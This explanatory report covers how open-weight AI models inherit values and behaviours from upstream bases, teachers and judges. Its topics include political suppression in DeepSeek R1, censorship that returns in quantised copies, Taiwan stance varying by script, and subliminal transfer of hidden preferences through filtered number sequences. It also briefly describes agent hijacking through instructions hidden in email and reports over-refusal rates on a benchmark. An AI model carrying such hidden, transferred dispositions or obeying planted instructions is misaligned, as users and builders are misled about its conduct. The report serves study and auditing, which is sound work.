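# Provenance records for values and behaviour inherited by open-weight AI models

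## How open-weight models are built from one another

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Many companies that sell AI products start from such a model instead of training their own, or train their own partly on text and scores that another company's model produced. The models used to make a new one are upstream of it, and the models made from it are downstream. Skills pass downstream, and sometimes habits of behaviour do too, such as a political framing or a readiness to help with dangerous requests. In a provenance record, a builder documents where a model came from, the evidence for that account, and the results of tests of the model's behaviour. Makers of ordinary software already keep a comparable list of a program's components, called a software bill of materials.

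### Weights and training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers that define this function, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

Developers set a model's weights in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour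 more likely. Developers make most of their deliberate choices about conduct, such as what the model should refuse, in post-training, but the model also picks up opinions and cultural defaults from the pretraining text.

### Ways of building on another model

The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a finished model's weights on new examples. The original model is the base model, even if it has already had post-training, and the resulting model is a derivative.

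Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less memory because it leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. The new model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B and A at rank 64 together contain 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the original's 16.8 million. A developer can publish the correction as a small separate file, called an adapter, which works only with its base model, or add it to the weights and publish what looks like an ordinary model.

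Merging requires no training. The developer combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. The merged model therefore has more than one parent.

Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits each instead of 16, so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), a release note from the main platform for sharing open models, says that one model needs 2 terabytes of memory in full and 600 gigabytes at 4 bits. It also describes 1-bit copies that are 86% smaller than the original and keep about 74% of its top-1 accuracy. A copy that has lost that much accuracy may not refuse the same requests as the original. Even careful testers tend to check quantised copies only for skill. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for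 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an 8-bit copy of the Chinese model. To confirm that quantisation had not significantly degraded performance, it reproduced the developer's scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, but a copy could match those scores and still behave differently from the original.

All these methods carry weights from one model to the next, but distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, so the two may share neither weights nor architecture. In one form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to imitate them. In the other, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which conveys far more information per word of text. Hugging Face recommends GOLD for this second form because it works even when the teacher and student split text into different tokens, so the student can come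 from any model family.

Synthetic data is a broader category that covers any training data a model wrote or rewrote, including answers, questions and whole documents. A model can also act as a judge by scoring another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The judge's preferences then determine which behaviour the training strengthens, even if the second model is never trained on anything the judge wrote.

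### A small lineage

Suppose an insurer downloads a 4-bit model to draft replies to customers. A hobbyist made that file by quantising a start-up's fine-tune. The start-up had trained a large company's base model on 20,000 sample answers generated by somebody else's commercial chatbot. The lineage of the insurer's file is the graph of these models, with an arrow, or hop, for each derivation step. The base model and the chatbot are both two hops upstream.

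The file still contains the base model's weights, altered and then rounded, so anyone who has both sets of weights can compare them. Because the file contains none of the chatbot's weights, the only evidence of the chatbot's role is what the start-up chose to record and whatever effect the 20,000 answers had on the model's behaviour.

Real lineages grow much larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face from the tags developers attach to their uploads. IBM's Granite 3.1, a medium-sized example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the base model's eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. The map includes links for fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantisations but not for teachers or judges,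 so the start-up's chatbot would not appear on it.

### How common the practice is

*Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring how closely models are related, reports that Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models by 23 November 2026. Derivatives cluster on a few bases. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, supplied the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. The count covers only models whose makers had declared a base, and it excludes copies merely repackaged for home computers. Even so, any tendency in a popular Qwen model can pass to a great many derivatives, often through third parties. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage models before they reach users.

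Developers can build on existing models quickly and with a small team. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models from two Qwen models in three months, with at most three dozen engineers and scientists.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, built its model Tenet the same way. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that the company had previously sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, dates Tenet's introduction to 20 August 2026. According to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, the company started with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and trained a rank-64 LoRA across the whole network. The LoRA adds a correction to each matrix it adapts but leaves Kimi K3's original weights unchanged.

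The training material was about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each gave the model a short request from a partner, a set of client documents and tools to search them. An expert's marking scheme, averaging 50 pass-or-fail criteria, came with each assignment. An older Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, marked the answers. Harvey compared it with heavier models and judged it the best compromise between quality and efficiency. The reward combined the share of criteria met with a count of the legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect score.

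Tenet thus has at least two upstream models, a base and a judge, both from Moonshot. A detailed marking scheme limits the effect of the judge's own preferences more than an open request to pick the better answer would, but the judge still decides whether a memo has dealt with a point adequately. Harvey also used synthetic data but does not name the model or models that wrote it. Tenet can call on specialised assistant models that Harvey trained on bases from two other Chinese families, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B. A law firm that buys the finished product may therefore depend on three model families.

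A model can also descend from others through its training data, as Inkling does. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released Inkling with open weights on 15 July 2026 and describes it as "trained from scratch". It has 975 billion parameters and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. No other model's weights went into it, but the company began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5". This stage used a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

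It is unclear how much the early imitation stage affects the final model's behaviour. Its share of computing power is a poor measure of its influence, because imitation sets the starting point for reinforcement learning. But 30 million scored attempts provide many opportunities to remove habits copied from another model.

A builder could easily miss that Inkling had a teacher model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the standard summary for people who want to use the model, attributes the training data to public sources, third parties and material "synthetically generated or augmented", but names no teacher. The company's longer technical note names Kimi K2.5, but introduces it with the word "including" and leaves the other teachers unnamed. Since the company offers Inkling as a base for fine-tuning, many models may end up two steps removed from Kimi K2.5 with no record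 of it.

### Capabilities, flaws and tendencies

Builders inherit different kinds of properties from upstream, and these need different tests. In its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI usefully reported its findings on performance, security and censorship separately.

Capability is what most builders are after. Tenet kept Kimi K3's legal knowledge while improving at long assignments: Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner, reports that it met every criterion on 19.7% of held-out tasks against 10.8% for the base. Unwanted limits come along too. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured how many tokens different models need for the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Qwen 2.5 needs 5.15 times as many for Hindi as for English, and a company that fine-tunes it for Hindi speakers will normally inherit that cost. (Câmara runs a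 company that develops its own models, and so has an interest in making inheritance look expensive. The token counts are easy to repeat.)

Capability scores are also less reliable than they look. On a test of corporate legal work, Tenet scored 74.0% and Kimi K3 scored 58.8%. But Harvey notes that Kimi K3 reaches 67.5% inside Harvey's own harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from the harness, not the new weights.

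A security flaw is a weakness that an attacker can use. In agent hijacking, for example, someone hides instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email carries them out. Attackers succeed only some of the time, so this flaw is also measured as a rate, though everyone agrees that the rate should be zero.

The remaining kind is a value-laden tendency, which concerns what is good, true or permitted. It is a type of behavioural disposition, a stable tendency to respond in one way over others across a stated class of situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses "propensities" for much the same thing, and includes biases, stylistic preferences and value alignment. A disposition is inherited if a model has it because of an upstream model, and not only because of its own builder's training. If the builder had run the same training on a different base, or with a different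 teacher or judge, the tendency would be absent or weaker. Hardly any builders can afford to run that comparison on a full-sized model.

Value-laden tendencies are the hardest of the three to record. They are statistical, so one answer proves little. If a tendency shows in a quarter of a model's answers, a test of 100 independent questions gives a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way. Tendencies also vary with the language of the question. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, politically sensitive questions in several languages, it went along with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A builder who tested only in English would have recorded a figure far too low for use in Chinese. A model may also behave differently when it answers questions than when it carries out tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2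 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten assignments to develop a working exploit.

Asking a model about its values is not enough to establish them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a model's stated preferences often diverge from its behaviour. Observing the behaviour is better but still incomplete. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the disposition behind them. Two models can agree on every question in a test and differ on the next one. An entry in a provenance record therefore has to give the prompts, language and setting along with the score.

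Another question is what counts as a fault. Thinking Machines Lab published scores on FORTRESS, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that resemble them. A model scores high on the dangerous set by refusing and on the harmless set by helping.

| Model | Dangerous requests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
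| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |

A company that runs a public chatbot for teenagers might accept Claude Fable 5's many needless refusals for the sake of safety, while a firm of defence analysts would find the model nearly unusable. Both would be reading the numbers correctly, so a record that simply marked such a model as defective would mislead one of them.

The table also shows that a student model can behave differently from its teacher. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab had trained to an internal specification of safe behaviour, refused far more of the dangerous requests than Kimi K2.5 did. This is somewhat reassuring about refusals, which the company set out to shape and then measured, but it isn't evidence about tendencies that nobody thought to look for. Harvey and Thinking Machines Lab both know more about their models' origins than their customers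 can, but neither can trace every habit to its source. This leaves the question of what a downstream builder should record about the models upstream and what it should test for itself.

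## Dispositions that come with the weights

A downloaded model favours some answers over others before its new owner trains it. Fine-tuning shifts those preferences, but a tendency can persist if few of the new examples relate to it. The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect this.

### How reward training treats a base model's preferences

Reinforcement learning that pursues nothing but a high score can push a model into strange text that happens to score well, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set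 out as follows:

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. The base model gives that answer with probability π_base(y|x), and the trained model gives it with probability π_r(y|x). The reward for the answer is r(x, y), and β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. If one answer was three times as likely as another before training and both earn the same reward, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

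Suppose a user asks two base models, A and B, to name the greatest thing in the world in one word. A answers "freedom" with probability 0.30 and "love" with probability 0.10, and B does so with the probabilities reversed. One company then trains A and another trains B, both with the same reward, which doubles the odds of "love" against "freedom". The odds of "freedom" to "love" fall from 3 to 1.5 in A, and from 1/3 to 1/6 in B. A is still more likely to answer "freedom" than "love", and its odds are still nine times B's.

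Any reward that the two companies shared would multiply the odds by the same factor in both models, so the ninefold gap would remain, though it might no longer be visible. If the reward multiplied the odds of "love" by 1,000 and left the other answers alone, both models would say "love" more than 99% of the time. Differences between base models are most visible where the reward favours no answer or favours one only weakly. For example, a company that rewards correct tax calculations gives no direct reward for preferring either love or freedom.

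The formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that each prompt's answer probabilities can change independently of the others. Real training stops early and adjusts weights that every answer shares, so a reward for tax calculations could unintentionally shift answers about love. Some developers use a very small penalty or none. Enough supervised fine-tuning could in principle overwrite any preference. The formula is a good reason to expect some persistence, but it can't predict how much a given model will show.

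### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

The reward often comes from a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually make one by training a finished language model on pairs of answers, each marked with the one that people preferred. A reward model is therefore also a derivative, and Christian and colleagues investigated whether it keeps its base model's preferences.

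The study tested ten leading open-weight reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Its 54 prompts were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the same question about the worst thing. The reward models scored possible one-word answers from a dictionary whose words psychologists had already sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern pursuing individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

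When asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning the two families' averages differed by a little under half a standard deviation.

The Llama-based models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten top-scoring answers included on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Love-like answers scored well in both families. A second dictionary, covering five kinds of moral concern, gave a less clear result. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family gave the higher ranking whether the question asked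 for the best thing or the worst. These rankings seem to reflect, at least partly, a preference for certain words regardless of their meaning.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the answer probabilities of the underlying language models, a small Llama and a small Gemma, in both their assistant and pretrained-only versions. They also compared assistant versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 across a wide range of sizes. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned towards "freedom" over "love" more than Gemma did, and the gap generally grew with model size. The preference therefore predates the reward models and, in the small pair, post-training.

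These findings cover only one-word answers to two questions. The researchers did not train chat assistants with these reward models, so any effect on an assistant's longer replies is an inference.

### How much training closes the gap

The ten reward models differed in their training data as well as their base models. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then levelled off without closing.

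A repeat of the experiment used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data helped, and mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more. This is evidence that an inherited preference can fade with enough data. The source of the data had little effect.

A reward model built on a small Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap with the other two did not close after 100,000 pairs. On the 77,000-pair dataset, the gap seemed, if anything, to widen. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from another research group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. But that group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its preferences, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of data quantity alone.

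Every run in the controlled experiment used a rank-32 LoRA, and full fine-tuning might have closed the gap sooner. Even so, 100,000 preference pairs is a lot for a company adapting someone else's model, and the company's own training data may be barely related to the preference. Harvey's legal assignments for Tenet, for example, would have had little to do with a choice between freedom and love.

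### Political suppression in DeepSeek's weights

Some Chinese models avoid or distort political subjects, which is more serious than a preference for certain words. A builder first has to know where this behaviour comes from. A hosted chatbot may decline a question because of its weights, or because separate software blocks the question or the answer. Someone who downloads the model inherits only the behaviour that comes from the weights.

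In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested 646 sensitive topics on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Twelve topics produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72, about 11% of the total, the reasoning mentioned at least one of the topic's keywords but the final answer contained none. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, so their results can't distinguish the effect of the weights from that of any filters the company had added.

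Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, showed that the suppression is also present in the downloadable version of R1. They collected 10,030 English prompts that three American models classified as harmless and R1 did not answer properly. Because they chose only prompts on which R1 failed, the collection cannot show how common the behaviour is, so they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 suppressed every answer on 66 topics and more than 90% of the answers on 86.

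In the main collection, 97.3% of the suppressed answers were stock statements praising China or its government's position, and only 2.7% were outright refusals. A builder who counted refusals would have missed nearly all of the suppressed answers. Naseh and colleagues found no suppression when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects, including nearly 2,000 that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. A company that uses R1 only for translation might therefore never encounter the problem.

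The downloaded version of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but Alibaba's web chatbot, running the same model, was much stricter. Anyone who judged QwQ by the chatbot would have recorded a disposition that the weights mostly lacked.

Later training can strengthen a tendency as well as weaken it. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, suppressed about 13% of the same prompts. The true difference between the two models is probably smaller, because the researchers chose these prompts because R1 had failed on them. Still, a builder who tested V3 and assumed that R1 would behave similarly would have badly underestimated how often R1 suppressed them.

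The pattern extends to other Chinese developers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country involved. The Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers were peaceful and supported the government. The gap between China and elsewhere appeared in open-weight models too. Liu and colleagues could not identify which part of a model's development caused it, or fully separate the effects of weights from those of filters. They note that the distinction matters because every copy of a model carries the restrictions in its weights, but not the filters run by the company.

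### Perplexity's attempt to train it out

The AI search company Perplexity tried to remove the suppression from R1 and released the weights of the resulting model, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025 (TestingCatalog, *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*). According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts in several languages. According to the model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using human annotators and AI judges. The card also reports that the model matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

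After retraining, R1 1776 suppressed none of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues sent it, but its answers may have become less accurate. The researchers had found a way to make the original R1 answer the same prompts, and they asked two OpenAI models to choose the more factual answer in 600 cases. One chose the original R1's answer in 62.5% of cases and the other in about 58%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. The result needs some caution because the researchers relied on AI judges and were comparing R1 1776 with a method of their own.

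The retraining was also fragile. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at full precision and as an 8-bit copy. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the full-precision model refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model described the protests, while the 8-bit copy responded that it could not answer.

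A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the full-precision model during development but ran the quantised version, which was worse, in its public service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Its training may have only slightly outweighed the old tendency, so that rounding the weights brought the tendency back. The researchers did not test that explanation, and they examined only one model at one lower precision.

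It is also unclear how much censorship the smaller model started with. DeepSeek made its base by training a Llama model on R1's answers. Rager and colleagues found that this base refused a wide range of topics sensitive in China, but Naseh and colleagues found suppression on only 0.15% of their prompts. The two studies used different questions and different criteria for a refusal, which may explain the difference.

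A clean test result for one model file does not show that compressed or fine-tuned versions of it are also clean. Perplexity's model page lists 12 quantised versions of the full-sized R1 1776 and 11 further fine-tunes.

### Political stance without refusals

Many people who run open-weight models at home choose an "uncensored" build, whose maker has edited the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Some users expect such a build to be politically neutral too. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tests that expectation with questions about Taiwan. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the study scores answers against the constitutional position of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. The scores therefore measure agreement with one side of a political dispute, and Ko openly acknowledges being on that side.

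The study covers two models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each in its original form and as an uncensored build. Ko wrote or borrowed 22 pairs of opposing statements. Sixteen pairs concerned Taiwan's sovereignty, three concerned the 1989 crackdown, and three covered similar questions about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea as a control. The models judged each statement in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. Software converted one script into the other character by character, so the Chinese wording stayed the same.

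For each pair, Ko subtracted the probability of a "yes" to Beijing's position from the probability of a "yes" to Taipei's. A model that always sided with Taipei would score +1, and one that always sided with Beijing would score −1. The averages for the sovereignty pairs were:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, uncensored | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
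| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, uncensored | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

Changing the script of the prompt moved Bolt's score far more than removing its refusals did. The original Bolt agreed that "Taiwan is part of the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) with probability 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. A poor grasp of Simplified Chinese can't explain this, because every model scored at least +0.92 on the control pairs in every script. NVIDIA had tested for unwanted bias only in English, where Bolt firmly rejects the statement.

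Bolt is a weak test of what removing refusals can do, however, because the original model refused only one of 243 open questions and the edit took full effect in only some of the weights. The edit did make Bolt more likely to say yes to statements on both sides, so a single yes-or-no question could easily mislead. Before the main study, Ko asked Bolt once, in Traditional characters, whether Taiwan was part of the PRC, and the uncensored build switched its answer to yes. The full set of paired statements showed no such change of stance.

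The wording of the statements also mattered. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the original Bolt's probability of agreeing in Simplified characters dropped from 0.91 to 0.23. But across all the sovereignty pairs, the gap between the two scripts narrowed only from 0.53 to 0.49. All four models were also compressed, at least in large part, to about 2 bits per weight, which may have affected their answers.

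Nobody has established why an American company's model answers this way. Simplified text about Taiwan comes mostly from mainland China, so the model may have learned to associate the script with Beijing's position. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web pages, Ko found that 14.5% of the Simplified pages mentioning Taiwan used phrases typical of Beijing, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Those pages are not the training data of either model. The tendency could also have come from the larger NVIDIA model that Bolt was compressed from, or from training data written by Chinese models. Whatever the cause, the tendency is already in the file that a company downloads to fine-tune Bolt.

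### Traits that weaken or disappear

In the uncensored Qwen, a fairly small edit substantially changed a disposition that came with the downloaded weights. The original refused 23 of 27 open questions about 1989, and the uncensored build refused none. The average score on the statements about 1989 rose from roughly zero to between +0.42 and +0.67, depending on the script. The model's answers on sovereignty also moved towards Taipei's side.

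Refusals seem to be easier to remove than the views that accompany them. After the edit, the uncensored Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with probabilities of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified characters and 0.80 in English. It also kept using the Chinese government's names for the events of 1989 as if they were its own.

Refusal rates and political slant can also move in opposite directions across a developer's successive models. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to describe politically sensitive pictures and people. Over four generations of Qwen, refusals became rarer while descriptions that advanced the Chinese government's account became more common. The four Qwen models differed in size and design, so the comparison cannot identify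 the cause. Still, a falling refusal rate is poor evidence that a political tendency has gone.

Instructions can suppress a tendency without any training. Ko gave the uncensored Qwen a four-sentence system prompt, which the model reads before each question, stating that the Republic of China was a sovereign state outside the PRC's jurisdiction. The model's sovereignty scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97, and the gap between scripts almost vanished. Since the prompt supplied the answers, this mostly shows that the model follows instructions. The weights had not changed, so anyone who reused them without the prompt would get the old behaviour back.

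Models from the same country can also start with different tendencies. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts on request, including posts based on factually grounded claims that were critical of China. Most of the Chinese models complied with those requests 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with requests based on comparable harmless claims. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the exception. The researchers used hosted versions, so filters may explain some of the difference. Even so, GLM-5.2's behaviour on this test could not have been predicted from its country of origin.

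## Dispositions that come from teachers and judges

A model can also acquire a disposition from another model without inheriting its weights. Sometimes the training data openly express the disposition, as when a student model imitates a chatbot's political essays and learns some of its politics. But students have also picked up preferences from text that never mentions them, from scores on their own writing, and from records of harmless computer tasks, and a builder could read all of that training data without finding anything wrong.

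### A liking for cats, passed on in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass on a liking for an animal through lists of numbers. They called the effect subliminal learning, and other groups have since repeated the experiment many times. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran it as follows:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
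2. They asked the teacher to continue short sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every continuation that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They took a student with the same base model as the teacher, left out the cat prompt, and trained the student to imitate the continuations.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

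When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's. In one version of the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 sequences answered "cat" 87% of the time. The preference can also appear unprompted, for example in a story the student tells. Many of the paper's students answered "Qwen", the name of their own model family, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. Testing with only direct questions would have missed most of the effect in those students.

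Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations, and the average shift can be written as a single vector:

v_teacher = average over prompts x of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

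Here h stands for the activations. Adding this vector to an ordinary copy of the model makes it favour cats without any cat prompt and slightly changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens, including numbers. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. As the student learns to reproduce those numbers, its activations shift in nearly the same direction as the teacher's.

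Blank and colleagues tested this account by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the cat prompt, students learned almost none of the preference from the resulting numbers. When they reversed the student's shift along its own learned vector, more than half of the preference disappeared. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer to students. In Qwen 2.5, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly had no effect, and students did not learn to prefer those animals either. A single vector does not fully explain the preference, since adding the student's vector to an untrained Qwen reproduced only part of the student's liking for cats.

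Part of what a student model inherits from its teacher may be an association with a subject rather than an opinion about it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how students trained only on numbers represent images. In 53 of 56 students, representations of unrelated images moved closer to the teacher's subject, and the shift was similar whether the teacher loved or hated the subject. The teacher's attitude had much more effect on the students' written answers. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

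### Whether teacher and student need the same base

Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. On the vector account, this may be because models with different bases represent the same concept in different directions, so the traces one model leaves in the numbers it generates have little effect on the other. If this were a strict rule, a builder could avoid subliminal learning by choosing a teacher from another model family.

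A teacher's preference can transfer to a student with different starting weights, but the effect is much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small research models that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among those students. When teacher and student had different starting weights and had read their pretraining text in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, by a median of less than one point. Some transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

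Part of the reason may be that a simple signal can carry the preference. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher's continuations began with each number, and generated new sequences at random with the same frequencies. These sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so the order and context of the numbers must matter more in OLMo.

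These are tiny models by current standards, and the tests covered only favourite animals, trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language. A builder can weaken this kind of transfer by giving the student a different base model than its teacher, but can't rule it out.

A teacher model's preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a student model acquires a teacher's preference from its answers to everyday instructions, even after a filter removes every answer that refers to the thing the teacher prefers. Other researchers have traced the spread of this effect between families to faint hints of the preference that survive the filter.

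### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Two papers from June 2026 suggested that subliminal learning might be a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Nief and colleagues argued this directly. They found that the effect grew stronger and then weaker as the rank increased. A liking for cats passed best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while very low ranks, very high ranks and full fine-tuning passed on little or nothing. Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning did not pass on the teacher's preference in any of three models. If these results held generally, builders who fine-tune all the weights would have little reason to worry about subliminal learning.

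Feng and colleagues re-examined the question in November. Nief's comparison had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, although low ranks need much larger steps. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. Transfer also depended on the number of different sequences in the training data. A fully fine-tuned student trained on 25,800 sequences named cats only 3% of the time, but one trained on 500,000 different sequences acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a set of 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not have the same effect. Tang and colleagues independently found transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

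The claim that subliminal learning exists only because of LoRA is therefore wrong. The June papers were right that full fine-tuning passes on very little with the small datasets they used. Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that produced the most transfer at each rank, so their figures show how strong the effect can get, not what a typical builder should expect.

Nief and colleagues also found that an inherited preference can depend on the system prompt, and this finding still stands. They trained students to like wolves under a standard system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, one student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so their results do not bear on this. A builder who tests a student under one system prompt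 and sells it with another could easily miss an inherited preference, or measure one that customers will never see.

Many small companies train a LoRA because it is cheap, but a low rank makes a hidden preference more likely to pass to the trained model. A small dataset makes this less likely, since Feng and colleagues found that transfer grew with the number of distinct examples at every rank. The same synthetic data could be harmless in one training run and harmful in another, so a record of the data is incomplete without the training method, the rank and the number of distinct examples.

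### Attitudes to harm in correct science answers

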